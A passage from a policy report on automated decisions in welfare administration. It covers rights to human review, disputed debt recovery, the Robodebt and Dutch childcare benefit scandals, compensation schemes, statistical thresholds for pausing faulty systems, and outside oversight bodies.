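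Britain loosened its restrictions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still contest a significant automated decision and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many benefit claims contain.

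These rights apply to decisions, so they do little for someone who cannot get past a chatbot to reach staff. A man asking why his payment is late has no new decision to contest, and Article 22 does not require the agency to answer its phone. Even when the right applies, the human intervention may be a letter several weeks later. The Missouri ruling went further in one respect, because the state had required people to speak with staff to get food aid and then failed to provide that conversation.

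California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, do not cover public benefits agencies. They come under the state's consumer privacy law, which defines a business as an organisation run for profit. The rules will let consumers opt out of the technology's use in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, though in some cases a business can offer an appeal to a person instead.

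Their definition of human involvement is still worth using. It requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, to analyse it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. An official who can only read out what is on the screen would not meet it.

### When human oversight is a formality

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that oversight can make matters worse by making a flawed system appear safe and leaving frontline staff to take the blame. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal showed that putting an official in the process does not by itself stop the harm.

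Experiments and field studies give a more mixed picture of how far people defer to software. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, though they may have trusted both too much.

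The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family to compare with the score. Many officials who approve automated benefit decisions, by contrast, see little beyond the software's result. They may also have little time, since an official who must clear 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each.

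Deference therefore seems to depend heavily on how an agency organizes the work. An official who takes over a distressed person's call is better placed than one who approves a list, because the caller can explain what the software got wrong. That advantage disappears if the official has no time to listen or no power to change the record.

Managers can test whether reviewers are checking the software's decisions by mixing in invented cases with known errors, without telling reviewers which cases are invented. A 99% approval rate alone can't settle this, because the software may be excellent or reviewers may be approving its decisions without looking at them. If reviewers catch only five of 50 planted errors, the agency should treat the process as fully automated, whatever its policy says, until it has given them more time, better information or the authority to disagree.

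## Pausing, correcting and compensating for wrong decisions

A kind conversation about a disputed debt is little help to a man if the agency still takes £60 from his benefit on Friday. The agency has to stop the deduction, correct the decision if it is wrong and repay what he has lost.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes how Mr D waited more than two months for a mistaken visa cancellation to be corrected. He had applied for asylum in Australia, and one division of a tribunal had sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs for a fresh decision. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. Staff recorded this finding without the reason, and the department's software automatically cancelled his temporary visa. His employer suspended him, which left a family of four with no income.

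Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which was enough to reveal the mistake. Staff told Mr D to apply for a new visa, then rejected his next two applications. When he complained, they replied that they could not review a decision once they had made it and that he should stop complaining about it. They granted his third application. The ombudsman advised other agencies to check an automated result whenever there is a serious question about it.

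### Three ways to handle a disputed debt

An agency can suspend recovery automatically when someone disputes a debt, suspend it only for people who ask, or keep collecting and refund the money later if the person was right.

Suppose a mother of two receives £300 a week, spends £290 of it on essentials and has no savings. The agency says she owes £960 and begins to deduct £60 a week. She disputes the debt at once, and the review takes eight weeks. If the agency suspends deductions only on request, she finds out after the third deduction that she has to ask for this separately from disputing the debt.

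| After eight weeks | Automatic suspension | Suspension on request | Recovery with later refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total deducted | £0 | £180 | £480 |
| Her money after essentials | £80 left over | £100 short | £400 short |
| Refund due if the debt is false | £0 | £180 | £480 |
| Still to collect if the debt is genuine | £960 | £780 | £480 |

If the debt is false, a full refund eventually leaves her with the same £80 under all three policies. But under the third, she has had to borrow £400 or leave that much in bills unpaid. The refund will not cover interest on a loan or get back a flat she has lost.

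If the debt is genuine, automatic suspension delays each instalment by eight weeks, which costs the state about £7 on a £960 debt at 5% annual interest. If the delay also made one genuine debt in 50 impossible to collect, the average loss would rise by £19. Some people will dispute debts only to put off paying, so an agency could require new evidence before it grants a second suspension for the same debt. The delay can also hurt a claimant who is still being overpaid, because her debt will grow during the review. The agency should tell her this and let her keep paying if she wants to.

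Automatic suspension is the best default for ordinary debts because it costs the state little. Continued recovery is easier to justify when there is evidence of organised fraud and the money is about to disappear, but an official should decide that case by case.

Suspending a decision to stop someone's benefit is more expensive, because the state has to keep paying. Eight weeks at £300 a week is £2,400, and if the decision was right, the agency may never recover most of it. But leaving the decision in force is also more dangerous for the person. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, as saying that automatic cancellation was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic impact" on jobseekers. A reasonable compromise is to keep paying enough for food and rent, and to review these cases first.

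Debt collection should be suspended as soon as someone tells any member of staff "I don't owe this", without a form. The suspension has to cover every method of collection. A report quoted by barnoldlaw (2021) says that after Robodebt the ombudsman received complaints about interest charges, bankruptcy and delays in reassessing debts. If the software stops the weekly deduction but leaves the case with a debt collector, the person will keep getting calls.

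### Proof and hardship

The agency should have to prove that a debt exists and how much is owed, which it did not do under Robodebt. A person who disputes a debt may still need to answer questions about their work or family, but failing to find a five-year-old payslip should not count as proof against them.

People cannot challenge a figure they do not understand. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, recall that the Australian Tax Office sent out up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts without explaining how the debts had arisen. It later apologised. A debt letter should contain:

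- the period, the amount for each payment and the calculation that connects them
- the source of the income figures and the rule that the agency applied
- whether software made the decision
- how to dispute it, by when, and a statement that recovery stops in the meantime
- the name and phone number of a team that can change the decision

Hardship is a separate matter from whether the debt is right, because someone may owe the full amount and still be unable to repay it this month. It is fair to ask people for some evidence, since they know most about their own spending, but their word should be enough for a first short pause. Applying for hardship relief is one more administrative burden, and those in most trouble may not complete the application. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists over-reliance on hardship processes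 among the reasons that Australia's home care programme may be speeding up older people's decline.

A cap on deductions protects people who never apply. In April 2025 Britain lowered its general cap on Universal Credit deductions from 25% to 15% of the standard allowance, the basic part of the payment. But a percentage cap doesn't account for what a household spends. A cap of 15% of the mother's whole £300 would still let the agency take £45 a week, leaving her £35 short because she has only £10 left after essentials. Limiting the deduction to that £10 would let her cover her essentials, though she would then need 96 weeks to repay £960.

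There is a good case for reducing or waiving a debt when repayment would take years, when collection would cost more than it brings in, or when the agency made the mistake and the person spent the money in good faith. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the software that calculates Australian pensions, which estimated A$1.33 billion in underpayments and A$3.67 billion in overpayments over three years. Few pensioners could have spotted such errors from their bank statements. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule left officials no discretion to reduce or waive debts.

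### Recommendations 18.1 and 18.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia adopt a comprehensive debt recovery policy that includes the national guideline for private debt collectors (Recommendation 18.1). Staff would have to consider each person's circumstances before starting recovery and respond proportionately to hardship. They would not start or continue recovery while someone disputed the debt, unless the law expressly allowed it. People would have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before staff referred it for recovery.

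The exception for express legal authority is a weak point, because a government that wants to keep collecting during disputes can pass a law permitting it, and the agency would still be following the recommendation.

In 2016 Parliament abolished the six-year limit on bringing proceedings to recover social security debts. Recommendation 18.2 was to restore it, as the Commission saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. A limit would protect people from demands about jobs they can barely remember, but Rhys Cauzzo's supposed overpayments were only about five years old, which is within the limit. The limit should also apply to deductions from benefits, since an agency can make those without going to court.

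The status of both recommendations in 2026 is unclear. Recommendation 18.2 has been implemented if Parliament has repealed section 1234B of the Social Security Act, as the Commission recommended. Recommendation 18.1 can be checked by looking at what happens to a deduction the day after somebody disputes it.

### Reviews that lead back to the same software

In merits review, a tribunal or officer looks at a decision afresh and has the power to replace it with a better one. The review's value depends on that power, which was the subject of two disputes in Australia in 2026.

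One case concerned Support at Home, which funds care for older people in their own homes. An assessor visits the person and enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the person's funding level and priority. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the software as a rules-based algorithm. Until November 2025, assessors could override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove this power.

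A man with early dementia may be able to dress himself but forget to unless his wife reminds him. If the assessor ticked the wrong box, a second assessment can correct the mistake, but if no question covers forgetting, another assessor will enter the same answers and get the same result.

The health department has blamed wrong results on the assessors who enter the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If the department is right, repeating the assessment is a reasonable remedy, but it won't help if, as critics argue, the rules themselves are at fault. It is also often slow. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

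Nobody has settled whether the aged care assessment tool produces correct results. Brennan and colleagues count 834 requests for review by March 2026, and Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that requests had risen nearly sixfold. These figures are evidence of dissatisfaction, but they don't measure how often the tool is wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October that the department had run the system unreasonably, but did not test whether its clinical results were correct. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department pointed to 22,000 trials of the questions and more than 200,000 completed assessments. The ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool.

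The department's main argument for the tool is fairness. Funding is limited, and a standard method should give two people with the same needs the same support, whichever assessor they get. Overrides would bring back some of the old inconsistency, and they could be expensive if assessors used them mostly to increase funding. If assessors raised the package by A$10,000 a year in 3% of 200,000 cases, the extra cost would be A$60 million a year. But when the rules miss something important, applying them consistently repeats the error for everyone with that problem.

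In July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, although the government voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, promised a different solution. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the MP Kate Chaney complained that the government's first fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect". The ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace any result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool is due in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee also called for legislation to allow overrides, according to *Australia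 Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

A workable override would require the assessor to record a reason, and a senior clinician could check a sample. If many assessors override the tool because of the same missing question, the department will know which question to add.

The other dispute is about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for 774,456 people. Parliament passed a law in August 2026 that permits automated decisions in the scheme. The government's main aim was to slow spending growth, which peaked at 22% in 2022–23 and was still 11.3% in the year to March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). It also wanted faster decisions and the more consistent assessments that an independent review had recommended in 2023. Chaney,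 who has proposed her own law on the subject, accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and leave staff more time for complicated ones.

Brennan and colleagues object that the bill went well beyond routine decisions by allowing software to make decisions that call for discretion or judgement, which they believe is unprecedented in Australian law. The bill also restricted people's rights to have those decisions reviewed. They were writing in May about the bill as introduced, so their criticisms may not all apply to the final Act.

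Disabled people could also lose much of the benefit of an appeal. According to Guardian Australia, managers told NDIS staff at a briefing that, under a new planning system, the tribunal would no longer be able to change a person's plan or restore funding, and could only send the plan back for another assessment. One manager added that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence. In a 2025 Federal Court of Australia case, the tribunal had sent a plan back with directions about what it must contain, including A$715 for one-to-one swimming. The agency appealed against two of the directions. If the tribunal can no longer give such directions, a person could win an appeal and still get the same plan again.

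NDIS's *Reviewing our decisions* (2026) promises that an internal review will provide written reasons, a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and, where possible, a result within 60 days. A review starts automatically if the agency misses certain deadlines. But the original decision stands during the review, so someone whose new plan has cut their home help has to manage with less. It has also become harder to get a new plan by another route. Only participants and their formal representatives can now request an early reassessment, and only after a significant and lasting change in their circumstances (NDIS, 2026), so a plan being wrong from the start is not sufficient grounds.

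### Repair in Australia and the Netherlands

After a mass error, the agency has to repeat all of this for hundreds of thousands of people. Australia began by refunding what people had repaid on averaged debts. The government knew how much each person had repaid, so it could return the money without asking for payslips or deciding what they had really owed. Some people probably got back money they did owe, but working out the true debts would have taken years.

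Refunds did not cover the consequences of losing the money. The first class action settled for A$112 million in 2021. An equal split among the 381,000 people due refunds would give each about A$294 before legal costs, which is very little for someone who had spent months fighting a false debt. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. If all the compensation goes to the roughly 125,000 people whose payments a bill would exempt from tax, they will receive an average of A$3,800. Carney puts the total cost of repaid and cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

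An agency can also compensate individuals without a lawsuit. Australia has a scheme for people harmed by defective administration. When the ombudsman asked whether Home Affairs had considered it for Mr D, the department answered that he had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme. The ombudsman considered that an agency that knows it caused hardship should tell the person about the scheme and apologise when it corrects the error. The department then agreed to do both.

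The harm in the Dutch case was harder to quantify, because parents had lost homes, jobs and sometimes their children as well as money. The government offered recognised victims a flat €30,000, and individual assessment if they had lost more. It expected several thousand victims and eventually compensated 44,000 people.

Individual assessment was very slow. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* quotes Janet Ramesar, a victim who became a city councillor, saying in 2024 that after more than four years she had "barely started with the financial redress". Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, whose debt had grown from €30,000 to €170,000, were still trying to get their two daughters back from foster care. Only 23 of the 722 families that had asked the authorities for help in such cases had their children home.

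In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients of the flat payments had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, their payments would total at least €600 million. The government had recognised these parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them the chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many had received such letters, but ministers barred staff from using the records. In 2026 government auditors found the records accurate.

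NRC relied on internal documents and seven people close to the operation. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the figure but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. The ministry had assumed that the records were incomplete and chosen to believe parents who said they had received nothing. That choice is understandable, since officials had spent years believing parents too little. A record that the office sent a letter doesn't prove that the letter arrived or that the debt was proportionate. So some of the 20,000 may have suffered a real injustice, though not the one the state compensated them for.

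### Fast, rough payment or slow, exact payment

Suppose 10,000 people apply for compensation and 6,000 of them are victims. A flat payment of €30,000 to everyone costs €300 million, of which €120 million goes to people who were not harmed. If staff instead spend 20 hours assessing each case, a team of 50 needs about two and a half years. At €60 an hour, the assessments cost €12 million, far less than the €120 million they save, but the average victim waits 15 months.

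Waiting further harms people already in distress. They may still have debts from the original decision, and they have to find old papers and describe the worst period of their lives to the state that caused it. Deceuninck complained that when something happens, officials "come with a questionnaire with tick boxes". A quick payment spares people most of this, but €30,000 can seem insulting to a family that lost its home. Paying many of the wrong people may also revive suspicion of the real victims.

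An agency can avoid much of this trade-off by paying in stages. It should first cancel the false debts and return the money it took, because its own records contain the amounts. It could then make a modest payment to everyone whose claim is consistent with those records. If each payment were €5,000 and the check screened out nobody, the 4,000 people who were not harmed would receive €20 million in total instead of €120 million. Only people who want more would then go through individual assessment, each with a single caseworker so that they don't have to tell their story twice.

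Some payments will still be wrong. Before it sends any, the agency should decide not to reclaim money from people who applied honestly, and tell them so in the letter. Otherwise families that have just come out of debt could receive another repayment demand from the same government.

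## Turning complaints, appeals and deaths into a signal to stop

Repairing a mass error is slow and expensive because the software has usually harmed many people before anyone stops it. An official who misreads a rule gets some cases wrong, but a colleague may read it correctly. Software repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers until someone notices that the cases share a cause.

At its height, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. If a quarter of them were wrong and each went to a different person, every week of delay in stopping the scheme would have affected another 5,000 people, or 50,000 over ten weeks. Under the older process, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, so the same error rate would have affected fewer than 1,000 people in ten weeks.

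An agency causes much of this delay by waiting for people to object. Someone who gets a false demand has to open it, find old payslips and dispute the debt, and then a reviewer has to examine the case. If the first results arrive after ten weeks, the software has already sent 50,000 wrong letters. The cases also go to different offices. The complaints team hears from a nurse who cannot upload a payslip, a tribunal hears from a student whose wages stopped in June, and a call handler hears from a man in tears. Each office can settle its own case without learning that the same rule caused all three.

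### Where the warnings about Robodebt stopped

Some of the first warnings came from inside the Department of Human Services. In November 2015, after the pilot in which most people had not replied, officials drafted a brief for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a senior manager decided not to send it to her. The Royal Commission said the reason might have been that Campbell preferred to hear the results orally, or that staff were afraid to give her bad news.

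Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the new process did not gather enough information to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. That same day Campbell emailed staff saying the department had not changed how it assessed income, which was false. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

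By then the department was receiving so many complaints that its complaints system was under strain. Its media team answered critics with standard lines that nobody had checked for accuracy. The New Daily reported the Commission's finding that Christian Porter, then acting minister, misled the public about the rate of complaints. The Australian Council of Social Service took its objections to Alan Tudge when he returned as minister. He fixed some practical problems with the website and letters but did nothing about income averaging or the reversed burden of proof.

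On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and its manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was right. She sent summaries of this and similar rulings to the chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, who accepts that she failed to set up a system to monitor the legal issues they raised. The department kept averaging for another two years and eight months.

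Officials had also come close to asking outside lawyers. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services requested legal advice on averaging, because the department had none on its use in the scheme. One internal draft recommended going to outside lawyers, but a later draft left this out. Malisa Golightly, Campbell's deputy, then wrote that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by seeking external advice, and the department did not pursue it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told staff to stop seeking the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found too little evidence of this and considered Golightly's decision the most likely reason they stopped.

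That July a barrister, Peter Hanks, raised serious questions about the scheme's legality in a conference paper. A department lawyer emailed a summary to Musolino while Hanks was still speaking, and Campbell had a version by 8:41 that evening. Again, nobody sought outside advice. Staff at the Department of Social Services also had doubts and obtained draft advice from a law firm in August 2018, but averaging continued for another 15 months. The Commission later recommended that government lawyers finalise draft advice within three months or record why finalising it is unnecessary.

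Human Services paid the consulting firm PwC its full fee of A$853,859 before tax for a report on the scheme, but never received the report. PwC had written it, and one draft was 106 pages long. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had stopped its delivery because the details were damaging. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that Golightly had stopped it without her, fearing that someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom of information law. Neither side kept a written record of the decision. PwC did show the minister slides that the anti-corruption commission considered just as critical, so he knew about the operational failures without the report. PwC's task did not include checking whether averaging produced accurate debts, and its draft called the policy's overall intent sound. Delivering the report would have left a record for others to find, but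 might not have exposed the central fault.

Officials reviewed deaths one at a time. In Rhys Cauzzo's case they asked whether staff had followed procedures. AAP reports that by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families had identified the scheme as a factor. No one comprehensively reviewed what such cases had in common.

Several of these warnings reached people who could have stopped the scheme or asked someone else to. The Commission accepted that Tudge believed Cabinet's decision bound him, but found that he could still have investigated and taken the problems to a more senior minister. Better information would probably not have been enough, because someone also needed a duty to act on it.

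### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was one of the best chances to end Robodebt. The Department of Social Services already held the 2014 legal advice that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. As the investigation began, the department's deputy head, Serena Wilson, asked for new advice on whether Human Services could average incomes "as a last resort".

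An official phoned one of the department's lawyers, who reported that afternoon that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Eight days later she sent a short email saying the practice was lawful. She answered "on a general basis", without knowing where the income information came from or what period it covered. The Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that pressure from the official had influenced it.

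On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department's first reply left out the 2014 advice. The investigators asked again because Human Services had meanwhile given them a 2015 document, according to which the proposal would need a change in the law. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, with the false explanation that Human Services had adjusted its plans and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

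The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson knew this was misleading. It disagreed with the Royal Commission about her colleague Catherine Halbert, who may have written the explanation honestly from what she could piece together. An honest official can pass on a false answer, so investigators should ask for the instructions given to lawyers as well as the advice. The instructions for the 2014 advice would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme.

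Human Services also tried to shape the Ombudsman's report. One official saw a chance to "effectively co-write" it, because the investigators were short of time and might paste in the department's wording. Another objected to words such as "improve" because they suggested something was wrong.

The report came out in April with a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, assuring readers that the scheme complied with the law, which he had not checked. By then the investigators had both pieces of legal advice, and a draft of their report had discussed legality, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left that passage out. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". Ministers and officials could cite the report against their critics, and the next minister, Michael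 Keenan, said he had relied on it. The officials who misled the Ombudsman bear much of the blame, but Glenn had enough information to say publicly that the legal question was unresolved.

### The warnings in the Netherlands

Reinier van Zutphen, the Dutch national ombudsman, told MPs that his office had published several reports since 2010 warning about the government's harsh approach to fraud. Taking them seriously would have prevented much suffering, he said, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*. He was defending his own office's record, but the dates of the reports support his account.

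The office's 2017 report on the CAF 11 case concerned 232 families who used one childcare agency, so it was easy to treat as a dispute about one investigation, although the all-or-nothing rule applied nationwide. In March that year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote an internal memo saying that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on the memo.

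Judges in Rotterdam raised concerns about the harsh approach in 2014. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, did not address them and changed course only in 2019. Its chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, said the law had seemed to leave no choice and that the tax authority had always told the court that parents would get a payment arrangement. He admitted the judges should have asked deeper questions, and called the failure to respond in 2014 "extremely regrettable".

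For those five years, counting the cases the benefits office lost in court would have given little warning. Parents were losing because the highest court read the law as severely as the office did. A warning system therefore has to track how harsh the consequences of decisions are, as well as how often courts or reviewers reverse them.

### Why appeals alone mislead

Suppose an agency sends 20,000 letters and 5,000 of them are wrong, an error rate of 25%. Two hundred people appeal against wrong letters and win, and another 50 appeal against correct letters and lose. One manager divides the 200 successful appeals by the 20,000 letters and reports an error rate of 1%, while another divides them by the 250 appeals and reports 80%.

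The Dutch benefits office's study has a similar gap. The 46 successful challenges were 69% of all challenges but only 8% of the 600 applications the risk model had selected. Neither figure shows how many of the 533 unchallenged decisions were wrong.

People in distress are probably among the least likely to appeal, because an appeal takes planning and self-control, which Christensen and colleagues say illness and poverty weaken. Carri Swann of the Child Poverty Action Group told Abrahams's committee that the most vulnerable claimants may be the least able to let the department know they are vulnerable. A fall in appeals can therefore mean that decisions have improved or that more people have given up.

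Agencies can also lower the count themselves. If staff cancel a debt whenever someone hires a lawyer, the case never reaches a ruling. Agencies should count every decision they change, including those they correct after a phone call or settle before a hearing.

### Linking cases to the rule that caused them

The case system should store a code with every automated decision, identifying the rule and software version that produced it. When the person complains, asks for a review or appeals, the system copies the code to the new record. Staff can then compare complaint rates between rules. If rule A leads to 30 complaints from 10,000 letters and rule B to 60 from 4,000, the rates are 3 and 15 per 1,000. Without the codes, staff might file rule B's complaints under "website", "debt" and "staff conduct", where none of the totals looks unusual.

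Some complaints will not mention a decision, so software can help by grouping complaints that describe similar problems. Staff also need to read a sample from each group, because letters written with the same chatbot can look alike even if their causes differ. India's national grievance portal, CPGRAMS, has such grouping tools to help officials find root causes. The Indian government publishes how many complaints officials close and how long they take. These are useful measures of speed, but an official can close 1,000 complaints about the same faulty rule without changing it. A better measure would be the number of rules corrected and how far complaints about each one then fell.

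Charities can find patterns that an agency's own records miss. The Child Poverty Action Group has collected more than 10,000 case studies from benefits advisers through its early warning system. Many describe extra support that the DWP should have given but did not, and Swann cited these cases to MPs as evidence that staff apply the support inconsistently. People who get help from an adviser are not a random sample, so the case studies cannot show how common a fault is. But if ten similar cases come from ten towns, the agency has good reason to measure it.

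Frontline staff should be able to report a problem against the same code. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for them to give feedback and for managers to respond. An agency could require someone outside the team that runs the software to answer each report in writing within five working days. Under that rule, Colleen Taylor's warning would have led a named person to record a decision about averaging.

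The Commission also recommended that significant tribunal rulings go to senior officials and that the tribunal publish them. Whenever an agency loses a case, it should check whether the same reasoning would undo other decisions. If it would, the agency should have 14 days to appeal or start applying the ruling to everyone affected, and it should stop using the rule at issue in the meantime. Under this process, Human Services could not have accepted the March 2017 ruling for one person and ignored it for everyone else.

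### A threshold for stopping

A random sample gives an agency evidence about people who never complain. Each week, reviewers pick 200 of the 20,000 decisions and recalculate each one independently. They should do this before the letters go out, so that the agency can stop a bad batch before it harms anyone. At two hours a case, the work takes 400 hours a week, or about 12 full-time staff.

Suppose reviewers normally reverse 5% of decisions. In a weekly sample of 200, they would expect to reverse 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. Twenty reversals would be more than three standard deviations above normal. If the real rate were still 5%, 20 or more reversals would occur in only about one week in 375, or once every seven years.

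| Reversals in 200 cases | What the agency does | How often chance alone would cause this |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | Corrects the individual cases | 98% of weeks |
| 17 to 19 | Reads the wrong decisions together within two days and looks for a shared rule | One week in 47 |
| 20 or more | Pauses the system | One week in 375 |

If a quarter of decisions were wrong, reviewers would expect to reverse about 50, so the first sample would almost certainly trigger a pause. Smaller faults would take longer to find. If the error rate doubled to 10%, each weekly sample would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 20 reversals, and the chance of at least one pause within four weeks would be about 95%.

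The agency must calculate the "normal" rate from a process it has good reason to trust, such as careful decisions by officers. If managers calculated it from faulty software that was wrong 25% of the time, 50 reversals would look normal. Even a normal rate of 5% means the agency gets 1,000 of its 20,000 weekly decisions wrong, and it should be trying to reduce that.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not depend on the rule they are testing. For a debt based on averaged income, they should get the fortnightly pay records from the employer, because repeating the averaging will only reproduce the software's result. In 2014, Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, which would be about 190 in a sample of 200. Some of those differences may have been small, so an agency should decide beforehand how large an error has to be to count,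 though even a generous margin would probably have stopped Robodebt in its first week.

This test would miss debts like those in the Dutch scandal, which were correct under the rule but far too harsh. Reviewers should separately count decisions whose consequences are out of proportion to the mistake, such as any repayment more than five times the underlying error. They should also sample extra cases involving people with vulnerability markers, since a general sample of 200 may include only a handful.

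### Deaths and serious harm

If even one case involves a death or serious harm, the agency should immediately suspend any action against the person or their family rather than wait for 20 cases. It should then check whether the same decision is about to affect anyone else in similar circumstances.

Reviewers can rarely tell from a single death what part a letter or a stopped payment played, since the person may also have been ill, bereaved or owed money elsewhere. They can learn more by comparing cases. They could list every death by suicide and case of serious harm that the agency knows about, whether from relatives, staff, charities or coroners, and record the decisions and letters each person received in the three months before. They would then record the same information for a random group of claimants of similar age, health and income.

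Suppose 12 of 40 people who died had recently received an automated debt letter. If 10% of the comparison group had received one, reviewers would have expected about four. The difference would be a strong enough reason to stop the letters while someone investigated. It would not prove that the letters contributed to the deaths, because people with unsettled lives may be more likely both to receive such letters and to be at risk.

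Referrals to social workers could provide an earlier warning. Tudge said that Centrelink's social workers dealt with about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk of suicide, or about 96 a week. If ten of those weekly referrals normally came shortly after a debt letter, a rise to 25 would give managers reason to review the letters without waiting for anyone to die. They would have to allow for the number of letters sent, because sending twice as many would raise the count even if each letter were no more harmful.

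The DWP conducts an internal review when a claimant dies or is seriously harmed and someone alleges that the department may have contributed. Its summary of these reviews identifies failures that could affect other people, such as poor information sharing between benefit teams. This is better than treating each case as unique, but a list of serious cases cannot show whether a particular decision was more common among people who were harmed than among other claimants. The list also omits deaths that nobody reported to the department.

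Coroners can supply some of the missing cases. For example, after the coroner warned about the standard letter sent to Tamara Logan, a useful response would cover her case and count how many people with similar flags were due to receive the same letter the following week.

### Who has to stop the system

The agency should name one official who must pause the system when it reaches the threshold. That official should not be responsible for the savings target or report to whoever is. Golightly, who was under pressure to deliver the scheme and put pressure on her own staff, was poorly placed to judge whether outside lawyers should examine it.

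The duty to pause the system should be automatic, because an official who is free to choose can always ask for another week of data, and in the example each week adds 5,000 people. The pause should begin the same day, and the official should notify the minister and the Ombudsman in writing so that nobody can quietly cancel it. A deputy needs the same power during holidays.

A pause also needs a definition. Pausing debt letters means sending no more of them and suspending recovery of every debt the same rule produced. Pausing software that calculates benefits means continuing to pay people the last amount known to be right, because stopping payments would cause the harm the alarm is supposed to prevent. During either pause, people should still be able to reach staff and make new claims.

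A false alarm would cost little compared with tracing and repaying thousands of people. If all 20,000 letters concerned genuine debts of £960 each, a week's delay would cost about £18,000 in interest at 5% a year, plus staff time. On the figures above, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every seven years.

Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. The team that runs the software would have to find and fix the fault, and independent reviewers would then check a fresh sample of 200. If the fault raised a legal question, a lawyer from outside the agency should be given full details of how the software works and answer the question in writing. A minister could still order a restart, but the order should be in writing, give reasons and go to Parliament within days.

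## Outside oversight: ombudsmen, courts, auditors and legislation

An agency can ignore warnings about its own software. Australia's Department of Human Services kept sending Robodebt letters even after most people in a pilot did not reply and the department lost a string of tribunal cases. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to be able to examine the software and, if necessary, make the agency stop using it. Six kinds of institution share this work, and their powers differ between countries. The examples in the table come from Australia and the Netherlands.

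| Institution | What it can see | What it can order | How fast it acts | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Agency files and, in Australia since 2025, computer systems | Nothing; it recommends | Months. The 2017 Robodebt investigation took about three | A complainant, or the ombudsman |
| Tribunal | The file of the person who appeals | A new decision for that person | Months, usually after an internal review | The person affected |
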